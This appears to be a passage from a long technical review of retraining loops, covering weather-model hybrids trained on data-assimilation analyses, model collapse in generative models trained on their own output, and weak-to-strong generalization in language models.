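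Observations may not be independent of the model they are meant to correct. Satellite readings have their own biases, and ERA-40 estimated part of the adjustment for these biases from the model's first guess. Dee warns that this could support or even strengthen the model's bias where other instruments are scarce.

In training, the first-generation hybrid then learned the wrong pressures as if they were correct. It supplied them as first guesses for the next set of analyses, and the second generation learned them again from those analyses. Barometer readings were available throughout, but the assimilation scheme let them correct the model only slightly.

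A different scheme might have used them better. *Correcting for Surface Pressure Background Bias in Ensemble-Based Analyses* (Baek, Szunyogh and colleagues, 2009) presents a method that estimates the pressure bias during assimilation, and Elliott and colleagues report that it was highly effective for SPEEDY. Another option is to give the hybrid the true height of the ground as an input. Elliott and colleagues suspect that flaws like the pressure bias, rather than retraining itself, explain the disappointing second generation. They have not tested either remedy with the hybrid, and their own forecasts give some reason for doubt, because nearly eliminating the pressure error had no lasting benefit for the ERA5-trained hybrid's forecasts of other variables.

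### Better forecasts, partly because they vary less

The forecast results look better for retraining. Elliott and colleagues started a ten-day forecast from every midnight and noon analysis of 2011. Within 12 to 24 hours, all three hybrids were more accurate than SPEEDY, even for variables whose analyses had not improved. At the lowest level, the ERA5-trained hybrid forecast wind four days ahead as accurately as SPEEDY did just under three days ahead.

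One to three days into the forecast, both hybrids trained on imperfect analyses became more accurate than the hybrid trained on the truth for most variables, even though they usually started from worse analyses. This was partly because their forecasts became smoother.

A forecast that runs long enough loses all trace of its starting state. It is then no better than a random day from the model's own climate, and if that climate is right on average, its mean squared error is

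$$\text{error}^2 = \text{variance of the real weather} + \text{variance of the forecasts}.$$

A model whose winds vary too little therefore has a lower error at long range, even though its forecasts contain no more information about the weather. Elliott and colleagues estimated this long-range error by fitting a curve to the forecasts of north–south wind at the middle level. It was 10.5 metres per second for the ERA5-trained hybrid, 10.1 for SPEEDY, 9.6 for the first generation and 9.8 for the second.

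These figures give a rough estimate of the missing variability. If the ERA5-trained hybrid varies as much as the real atmosphere, the variance of each is half of 10.52², or about 55. The first-generation hybrid's variance is then 9.57² − 55, or about 36, so its wind variations are typically about a fifth too small. The second generation's are about a seventh too small. The loss therefore did not grow from the first generation to the second, though two generations are too few to establish a trend.

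The three hybrids differ only in their training data, so the difference in their results must come from that data. One possible explanation, which Elliott and colleagues do not test, is that errors in the training inputs weaken the relationships a regression can find. If an analysis gives a wind of 10 metres per second but the real wind could have been 7 or 13, the best prediction of what follows is closer to the average than it would be if the analysis were exact.

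Smoothing may not account for the whole improvement. The two hybrids trained on analyses that came from SPEEDY or from a hybrid, so those analyses probably resembled the states that such a model produces naturally. ERA5 describes an atmosphere that a coarse model cannot fully sustain, and a forecast that starts close to ERA5 may lose accuracy as it drifts back to the model's own climate. Elliott and colleagues consider this a likely factor but do not measure its contribution. The smoother hybrids are better at longer range for someone who wants a single forecast with a low average error, but they would be a poor choice for an ensemble, which has to cover the full range of possible weather.

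### A one-variable illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on the strength of the observations. Suppose that a model has one systematic error, $b$, and that each generation of retraining adds a further error $e$. Data assimilation then removes a fraction $K$ of the total, so that

$$b_{n+1} = (1-K)(b_n + e).$$

The error stops changing when $b_{n+1}$ equals $b_n$, which happens at

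$$b = \frac{e(1-K)}{K}.$$

The formula is the same as for the simulator that cooled a town a little in every forecast, but each step is now one generation instead of six hours. If $K$ is 0.5, the error settles at $e$. If $K$ is 0.1, it settles at $9e$. If $K$ is zero, the observations have no effect, and the error grows by $e$ every generation, without limit. In the table, the error starts at zero and $e$ is 0.1 °C.

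| Generation | K = 0.5 | K = 0.1 | K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 °C | 0.09 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 2 | 0.08 °C | 0.17 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 5 | 0.10 °C | 0.37 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 10 | 0.10 °C | 0.59 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Limit | 0.1 °C | 0.9 °C | none |

Even weak observations keep the error finite, but it can take many generations to approach its limit. With K = 0.1, the error needs 22 generations to reach 90% of its final size. After two or three generations, this case would be hard to tell apart from one with no observations.

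The illustration leaves out a great deal. Observations can have a bias of their own, and the error then settles at that bias plus $e(1-K)/K$. $K$ also varies from place to place and depends on how uncertain the model's forecasts appear to be. If retraining makes the forecasts agree more closely with one another without making them more accurate, $K$ will shrink. The illustration also follows only one systematic error, so it cannot represent a loss of variability.

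Retraining doesn't always add error. A network can learn the correct change even from biased analyses, as in the example of the cooled town. If that network then supplied the first guesses for a new set of analyses, it would add no further cooling, and the observations would gradually remove the remaining bias. Something like this may have happened at SPEEDY's upper levels.

Elliott and colleagues' other results match the illustration only loosely. The surface-pressure error behaved as if $K$ and $e$ were both close to zero, since the hybrids copied it without making it noticeably larger. The error in temperature at the lowest level rose by 2.4% in the first generation and by a further 11% in the second, whereas in the illustration each increase is smaller than the last. Those percentages include random error, and nobody ran a third generation to see whether the growth would slow.

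### Other models that alternate assimilation and training

Elliott and colleagues took their retraining method from *Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System* (Wikner, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), where it worked better. Wikner and colleagues tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces irregular ripples along a line. They measured the ripples at 16 of 64 points and deliberately made one coefficient in their physics model 20% too large. They then trained a reservoir hybrid on the model's analyses, as in the SPEEDY experiments.

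When the first two generations of this hybrid supplied the first guesses, the error of the analyses fell substantially, including at the points without measurements. Later generations brought smaller improvements. The forecasts improved much less than the analyses. They remained useful for about 10% longer after one retraining, and further retraining did not help.

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A wrong coefficient makes the ripples develop incorrectly, and regular measurements repeatedly reveal the error. SPEEDY's mountains shift the pressure by a nearly constant amount, which the assimilation scheme could not detect as an error. Wikner and colleagues had warned that biases in the physics model would enter the training data, which would make them harder to correct. They suggested using one physics model for the assimilation and another inside the hybrid, so that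 the two would not have the same faults.

They also found, in a simpler system with three variables, that the hybrid did best when the assimilation gave measurements more weight than was best for the physics model alone. They tentatively suggest that the hybrid needs to learn how the measurements differ from the physics model, and that the extra weight helps with this even if it makes the analyses noisier. In each experiment, Elliott and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest analysis error, and that setting may not produce the best training data.

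In *Combining data assimilation and machine learning to emulate a dynamical model*, Brajard, Carrassi and colleagues (2020) began without a physics model. They emulated Lorenz 96, a chaotic system of 40 interacting values arranged in a ring, somewhat like weather around a circle of latitude. At each of 40,000 time steps, they measured 20 randomly chosen values with a typical error of 1. They filled the gaps by drawing smooth curves between the measurements and trained a small network on the result. Then, for up to 50 rounds, they used the network for data assimilation and retrained it on the new analyses.

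The smooth curves had a typical error of 2.32. The final network's analyses had an error of 0.80, smaller than that of the measurements, while assimilation with the true equations reached 0.34. The network started untrained and became a fairly good model of the system by learning repeatedly from analyses it had helped to make. The information came from the measurements and from the network's design, which included multiplication because equations for fluids often do.

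This experiment had several advantages over the one with SPEEDY. The measured locations changed at every step, so no part of the system went unobserved for long. Brajard and colleagues also used the estimated uncertainty of each analysis to give less weight to doubtful values in training. And they kept the network from the round with the best forecasts, which they could identify only because they had the true equations. A forecaster would have to judge from new observations when to stop retraining.

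The forecasts became much worse when less than half of the values were measured, but measuring more than half brought no obvious benefit. Brajard and colleagues expect this threshold to be specific to their system. Their network also produced too few extreme values, and more noise in the measurements reduced its variability further. The retrained SPEEDY hybrids had the same weakness, but mountains and poles can't explain it here because this system has neither.

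A recent ocean model uses the same approach with more complicated networks. In *Incomplete Observations Boost Evolutionary Performance in Ocean Modeling*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 800 complete maps of sea surface temperature from a climate simulator. They then used about 1,500 more samples, hiding roughly two thirds of each map and adding noise to the rest. Over 17 rounds, the model filled in the missing areas and they retrained it on the completed maps.

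The model's error in filling the gaps fell from 0.97 to 0.70 °C. To check whether it had also learned more about how the ocean changes, Kong and colleagues gave it complete, correct maps and had it predict the next one. That error fell from 0.93 to 0.74 °C, so the retraining also improved the forecasts themselves, at least over one step. But the comparison is with the model before it received any of the 1,500 samples, so the gain reflects both the new measurements and the repetition of the loop. They also tried real satellite data from the Arctic, but had no complete maps to score against and judged the results mainly by eye.

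### Using observations to correct the model directly

Forecasting centres seldom repeat the loop. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, explain that for a well-tuned system, redoing a whole reanalysis takes too much computation to justify the small improvement it would bring. Developers usually stop after training once on existing analyses.

Farchi and colleagues, most of them at ECMWF, work on a network that corrects the IFS as it runs. They first trained it in this usual way, to predict the corrections that observations had made to the IFS's first guesses. In forecasts for 2025, the network reduced errors by up to about 4%, mainly in the first two days. It had learned the total error that builds up over a 12-hour period, and they divided that total evenly among the model's time steps, although real errors don't grow evenly.

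Farchi and colleagues next used real observations to adjust the network. They started the corrected model from an existing analysis, compared its forecast with two days of observations, and changed the network's weights to reduce the mismatch, while holding the starting state fixed. An ordinary assimilation scheme would reduce the mismatch by changing the starting state, which improves that day's analysis but leaves the model as it was.

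Even this did not work at first. As the network trained on 2024 in order, it appeared to cut some forecast errors by more than 10%. But those forecasts began three hours into the same two-day periods it was training on, so it had already adjusted to observations from the days it was forecasting. When Farchi and colleagues tested it on 2025, it got steadily worse the longer it had trained. The IFS's errors change with the seasons and the weather, and a network that keeps adjusting to the latest days can lose what it learned from earlier ones.

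They then used the two-day periods from 2024 in random order and averaged the adjustments from eight of them at a time. With this change, the forecasts for 2025 improved as training went on. The energy of the winds was indistinguishable from that of the uncorrected IFS, so the network had not gained accuracy by smoothing the forecasts, as the retrained SPEEDY hybrids partly had. Both versions had real observations from the same year and the same starting analyses, so whether the corrections worked on new weather depended on how the observations changed the weights.

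*Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) goes further, describing a framework that learns from noisy observations how to adjust both the model and the settings of the assimilation scheme. In principle, such a system could learn to give observations more weight where the model is overconfident. It would still have to work out whether a mismatch comes from the model, the starting state or the instruments. Dee points out that attributing a bias to the wrong source makes the analyses agree with the biased one.

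Farchi and colleagues' network made the forecasts worse between 30° south and 30° north, so they switched it off there. They suspect that it needs information about humidity and neighbouring columns of air, neither of which it currently receives.

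## Generative models trained repeatedly on their own output

In a retraining loop where observations have no influence, errors can build up without limit from one generation to the next. Research on model collapse began with loops in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues, a small language model's writing deteriorated over nine generations. Later experiments kept the original data or added fresh data in each generation, and most found much less deterioration.

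### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model each block and had it generate the next 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, then used it to generate the continuations for training the one after it. In the main experiment, only the first model was trained on the real articles, although the articles still served as prompts.

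The team measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts the next token, on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, so the later models were clearly worse than the first. Shumailov and colleagues note, however, that a model can still learn part of the task from generated text.

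The decline is easier to see in the writing. One prompt was about who designed medieval English church towers. The first model continued with muddled sentences about revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a long list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team penalized repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition was not the underlying cause.

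Later models generated more of the sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, so their output became more typical. At the same time, they generated some sequences that the first model would never have produced, because each generation had learned its predecessors' mistakes.

In another experiment, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, and performance fell only slightly. These models made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the real articles may not explain the whole difference.

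### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions jackrabbits, and a perfect model generates 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions jackrabbits is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on these sentences can't learn that jackrabbits exist, and neither can any model after it. A topic that appears in one sentence in ten has almost no chance of vanishing in a single generation, but its share drifts up and down at random and will reach either zero or 100% after enough generations.

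Shumailov and colleagues prove that this process always ends with a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so the jackrabbits have a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing and the more common topic has a 90% chance. The team calls the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

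Losing rare cases can also change how much a model gains from more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Tale of Tails*, using theory and experiments on arithmetic and text. They found that models trained on synthetic data can stop improving as the dataset grows, and can lose skills that earlier models had.

### How a bell curve narrows

The loss of variety is easy to calculate for a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each generation, draw $n$ numbers from the current curve, fit a new curve to them and throw the numbers away. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its mean is the sample mean $\bar{x}$, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

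$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu)^2 - (\bar{x} - \mu)^2.$$

On average, the sum after the second equals sign is $\sigma^2$. The term subtracted from it is the squared error of the sample mean, which averages $\sigma^2/n$. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore

$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2,$$

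and after $t$ generations it is $(1 - 1/n)^t\,\sigma^2$. With 100 numbers per generation, the curve loses 1% of its variance each time and half of it in about 69 generations. With a million numbers, losing half takes about 693,000 generations.

The mean also moves, and its expected squared movement, summed over all generations, is exactly $\sigma^2$. The curve therefore ends as a spike, typically one standard deviation from the original mean, as if the process had replaced the whole curve with a single number drawn from it.

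Statisticians often divide by $n - 1$ instead of $n$, which makes the estimated variance right on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with this correction. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. One of each gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, while in a few runs it grows enough to keep the average steady. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical run loses half its variance in about 68 generations with the correction and about 34 without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single run. Developers of large language models can afford only one run, so an average over many is of little use to them.

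OPT-125m deteriorated faster than sampling noise alone can easily explain, and the way the models generated text probably contributed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows the five most promising continuations at each step and so produces likely text more often than a fair sample would. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTIFAI* that such methods would over-represent common patterns even if the model were perfect. A generation method that removes 10% of the variance each time will remove half of it in about seven generations, however large the sample.

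The model's own limitations also cause errors. For example, even with unlimited data, a single bell curve can't represent two separate peaks and may have its highest point in the gap between them.

### Replacing the data every generation

In these calculations, new synthetic data completely replaces the old data. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this setup with diffusion models and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained the first model on up to 32,768 photographs. They then trained each later model from scratch on the same number of images generated by its predecessor. To see whether a model was creating anything new, they measured how much each generated image differed from the most similar image in the model's training set.

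The early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training data. The average distance between generated images and their nearest training images fell almost exponentially, and it fell faster when the training set was smaller. With only 1,024 training photographs, even the first model mostly copied them.

The images had gathered into many tight clusters, although their overall range stayed fairly stable. A measure such as variance can miss this. Suppose a class of 30 children all draw different animals, and a later class draws only horses and snails. The later drawings still vary a lot overall, but there is much less to learn from them. Shi and colleagues found that entropy, which also reflects how closely the images cluster, tracked copying much better than variance did. Its correlation with the logarithm of the distance score was 0.91. When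 they chose training images with higher entropy, the decline slowed.

They also report that variance usually takes so many generations to become negligible that its loss is rarely a practical concern, whereas image quality and diversity fall quickly.

### Keeping all the earlier data

People who publish AI-generated text don't delete the older text on the web. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacement with accumulation, where each model trains on the original data and everything that earlier models generated. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The original data was therefore synthetic too, but it counted as real because the researchers also tested the models on TinyStories.

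For every model, the error on test stories rose from generation to generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when data accumulated. Models trained with replacement deteriorated faster when text was sampled at a lower temperature, which favours likely words. This fits the idea that biased generation speeds up collapse.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained some models on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Those models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

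Results for other kinds of data were more mixed. With accumulation, the error of a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed roughly constant over eight generations. The error of a variational autoencoder (a simpler kind of image model) trained on photographs of faces still rose, but far more slowly than with replacement. Its faces continued to vary in major ways such as gender, but some less common details, such as glasses, disappeared.

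Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy answers. Write $w_n$ for the fitted rule in generation $n$ and $w_0$ for the true rule. Each generation takes the same inputs, uses the latest rule to produce answers and adds random noise. Fitting a rule to one such batch alone would give the latest rule plus a random error $e_n$. With replacement, therefore,

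$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n.$$

The errors are independent, so their variances add up. If each has variance $s^2$, the total after $n$ generations is $n s^2$.

With accumulation, the newest batch is only one part in $n$ of the data. Fitting the rest would give $w_{n-1}$ again, and fitting the newest batch alone would give $w_{n-1} + e_n$. Because the inputs are the same in every batch, the combined fit is the weighted average of the two:

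$$w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

Dividing an error by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the total is

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s^2 \approx 1.64\,s^2.$$

The paper gives $s^2$ as $\sigma^2 d/(T - d - 1)$, for $d$ independent inputs with equal variance, $T$ examples per batch and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64%, however many generations follow, even though the share of real data falls toward zero. But it also never falls below the first model's error, so the added synthetic data doesn't help.

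### A fixed share of fresh data

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied a loop in which every training set combines a fixed share of fresh real examples with output from the latest model, and older data is discarded. In one experiment, the real data were points in five clusters in ten dimensions, and the loop ran for 20 generations. With 90% fresh real data, the clusters remained stable. With 50%, they spread out visibly but kept their structure. With 10%, the points scattered further and further. Experiments with images of clothing gave similar results.

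Here the loop spread the data out, while the repeatedly fitted bell curve became narrower. Whether the data spreads or narrows depends on which errors dominate. Drawing too few samples tends to lose variety, but a network's mistakes in turning noise into data can put points where no real data exists.

Khelifa and colleagues derive a rule for how these errors build up. Apart from a constant, the model's total mismatch with the real data is roughly proportional to the sum of the errors added in each generation, with each error multiplied by $(1 - α)^2$ for every generation since, where α is the share of real data in the training set. Mixing in real data shrinks the difference between the training data and the truth to $1 - α$ of its former size, and this factor is squared because the mismatch is a squared measure. With 10% fresh data, 81% of an error remains after one generation and 12% after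 ten. With 90% fresh data, only 1% remains after one generation. The fresh share works much like the weight K of the observations in the retrained weather model, except that fresh samples have no bias.

The derivation assumes that each generation's error is small and that the errors add up to a finite total. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the mismatch can't settle to zero if the errors instead stay above some minimum. They ignore errors from running the diffusion process in discrete steps, and they don't know whether the loop approaches a final distribution.

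Regression allows a rough comparison of all these methods. If a share α of each generation's training data is fresh, the error variance is $(1 - α)^2$ times the previous generation's, plus $s^2$. The table shows the total error variance relative to the first model's.

| Training data in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 | none |
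| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| 10% fresh real data, 90% synthetic | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 90% fresh real data, 10% synthetic | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Original batch plus all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation does better than 10% fresh data even though it uses only one batch of real data. Over 100 generations, the loop with 10% fresh data receives nearly 11 batches' worth of real examples but discards them after use. A model trained only on those real examples, all together, would have an error of about 0.09. However, accumulation makes the training set 100 times as large by the hundredth generation. Shi and colleagues describe a compromise studied by Kazdan and colleagues, in which each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of all the data so far. Under certain conditions, this also keeps the error from growing without limit.

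### Can a little synthetic data do lasting harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They warn in the abstract that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same line of work with a figure of 0.1%. The theorem has no threshold and applies to any share of synthetic data that doesn't shrink toward zero.

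The theorem concerns regression on a mixture of real examples and examples whose answers come from a wrong rule. If $p$ is the synthetic share, $c^2$ the average squared difference between the two rules' answers, and $n$ now the total number of examples, the error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, and the first term doesn't get that small until there are 10,000 examples per input variable. A synthetic share of 10% adds an error of 0.01, which the first term matches at only 100 examples per variable. So even a little flawed data limits how far the error can fall, but a developer with a modest dataset may never reach that limit.

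The earlier calculation for mixing a short weather record with a biased simulation supports the same conclusion, because the best weight for the simulation falls to zero as the real record grows. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same in a test with 10,000 real examples and 100 input variables, where discarding the synthetic data worked best. Forecasters can't rely on real data alone in this way, because they can't collect another thousand years of observations.

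The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories from an existing dataset and stories written by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of the model-written stories slowed improvement. The researchers expect improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't continue that far. When trained only on model-written stories, larger models did better than smaller ones on fewer than 10 billion tokens but worse on more than 30 billion, probably because they learned the stories' flaws more closely.

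This result and the one on accumulation are compatible because they assume different errors. In the accumulation proof, every model has the right form and errs only because of random noise, so larger batches bring all the models closer to the truth. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic answers come from a rule that stays equally wrong however much data it produces. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) also notes that Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single round of training rather than a loop.

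Barzilai and Shamir extend the optimistic result from regression to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. If data accumulates across generations and the batches are large enough, every model stays about as close to the truth as the first, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The required batch size grows slowly with the number of generations, increasing less than 16-fold from 1,000 generations to a million.

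The proof assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly with its parameters, that every parameter has a detectable effect on the data, and that no parameter setting rules out outcomes that another allows. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. That is debatable, because large networks often have weights that can change with almost no effect on their output.

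They also show that some conditions are necessary. For any batch size, they construct a family of models in which the first generation is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing badly, even though the original data remains in the training set. In another family, collapse always happens eventually, and larger batches can delay it only slightly. These cases are artificial, but they disprove the general claim that keeping the original data is enough to prevent such failures.

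*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a more practical example. Researchers with thousands of possible inputs, such as gene measurements, often rank them by how closely they seem related to the outcome and discard the lowest before fitting a model. If a model's own predictions replace the real outcomes at this stage, useful inputs can fall in the ranking and be discarded. The final model then cannot use them, however well the researchers fit it. Zhang and Chen saw this happen in a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Accumulating data across rounds helps if the combined data still ranks the useful inputs highest. If the ranking is already wrong, more data only makes the error more certain. Including a fixed share of real outcomes keeps some correct information in every round but does not reduce the random error in the ranking.

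Adding real data can also only delay the decline. Shabgahi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models, including one with about a billion weights, in six stages. At each stage they added a new batch of human-written text but had the latest model rewrite all the earlier batches. The share of untouched human text fell from 100% to about 15%, and collapse appeared reliably within the six stages. Accumulation in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense would have kept the original text as the dataset grew.

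Shabgahi and colleagues also found that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text it generated itself. They therefore excluded from the training error any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. This change let models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The method slows the loss of rarer patterns and doesn't require identifying which text is synthetic.

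### Different meanings of collapse

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse". *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four uses of the term in earlier papers: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artifacts that grow stronger over time. They use the first definition, so they do not count an error that rises by 64% and then stops rising as collapse.

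*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* instead compares a model's error with what the same amount of real data would have achieved. In the regression example, accumulation's error after 100 generations is 1.63 times the first model's, but 100 batches of real data would have cut it to about 0.01 times, so the ratio is about 163. The ratio for replacement is only 100, because each model trains on one batch and is compared with a model trained on one batch of real data. Accumulation therefore looks worse by this measure, although its error is about 60 times smaller than replacement's.

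The table applies four possible tests for collapse to the same regression.

| Test for collapse | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit as generations pass | yes | no |
| Error is far above what equally many real examples would give | yes | yes |
| A single run ends far from the truth after enough generations, however large the batches | yes | no |
| Error levels off above zero as all batches grow, with the number of generations fixed | no | no |

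The last test is close to the one in *Strong Model Collapse*. Both loops pass it here because larger batches remove the only kind of error in the example, but they would fail if the error were systematic.

None of these tests detects a loss of variety, because a regression gives only one answer for each input. Accumulation kept the error fairly low for the generated faces, but glasses disappeared from them. That might satisfy someone who wants typical faces, but not someone who needs pictures of people with glasses.

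The choice of definition also affects practical advice. A company deciding whether to leave some AI-generated text in its training data needs to know how much better its model would be without that text. A bound on the error after infinitely many generations doesn't measure that improvement, but it does help in judging whether AI-generated text on the web will make future models useless. On that question, the theory is somewhat reassuring as long as the original text remains available.

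### Models that train on one another

The web contains text from many models, and a new model may train on output from all of them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, published in May 2026, treats this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. The network also includes sources of real data and models that have stopped training, whose errors no longer change.

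Whether a model collapses depends on where its data comes from, directly or through other models. In one of the paper's examples, model 4 trains only on its own output and collapses. Model 5 trains on output from model 4 and from model 2, which never changes. It also collapses, because model 4's growing errors keep reaching it. If half of its data comes from each, model 5 inherits half of model 4's error, or a quarter of the squared error, which still grows without limit. Model 6 trains only on output from model 3, which trains on two unchanging sources, so model 6 does not collapse even though it trains on no real data directly.

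A little reliable data is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse, because every model that contributes to the training data, even indirectly, needs a reliable source of its own. The result holds for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a wider class of statistical models. Collapse here means that errors keep growing, so a model can avoid it and still inherit the fixed mistakes of a source that has stopped training.

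The earlier study *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considered models that each learn from all the others. According to the 2026 paper, the 2025 results suggest that this exchange can improve the models but also makes them more alike. Both effects are plausible, since each model's output can contain information the others lack, and all the models end up training on similar data.

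### One round compared with many

Most weather emulators train on generated data only once, so errors can't build up over generations. In the regression example, a student trained on one batch of its teacher's output has twice the teacher's squared error, but a student trained on 1,000 batches has only 0.1% more error than the teacher. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem in a single round when the teacher can generate output with little compute, as DLESyM did.

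Xie and Hu make a similar distinction for language models in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). They describe experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's preference, such as a liking for owls, from generated data that seemed unrelated to it. This happened in one round of distillation, and they list the survival of such traits over several rounds as an open question.

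An emulator trained on squared error only has to learn an average, whereas a generative model has to learn the full range of possible outputs from a limited sample. If a rare output is missing from that sample, the model learns that it doesn't occur, and averaging can't recover it.

The largest difference is probably that observations corrected the training data in ERA5 and in both rounds of the SPEEDY experiment, while a loop with replacement has no outside correction. Modelling a physical system does not prevent decline by itself, since the turbulence emulators in *Static and Dynamic Diffusion Emulators* also got worse when they were retrained on their own output. Language models can have outside correction too, if people or programs check the generated text before the next model trains on it. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback about the truth greatly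 reduced the risk of collapse.

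## Language-model students that outperform their teachers

Models that train repeatedly on their predecessors' text tend to get worse unless other data corrects them. But a single round of training on a weaker model's output can produce a student that outperforms its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models almost always became more accurate than the small ones.

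### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

The team, at OpenAI, was preparing for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people. The team first fine-tuned it on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best the large model could do. They measured success by

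$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models were all relatives of GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 sets of two-choice language questions, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This failure is important because developers use reward models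 to train chatbots on human judgments.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The confidence reward slightly worsened results for smaller students. In chess, training in stages helped, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one. This helped only a little on language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

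The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 20 of their shared answers are wrong. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to copy them.

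### Learning from smaller models in 2026

Much of the recent work uses on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher generated. When the student then generates its own text, a small mistake can lead to sentences unlike any in its training data, much as a weather network in a rollout soon receives states that no simulator produced. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers during training as well. At each position in an answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them.

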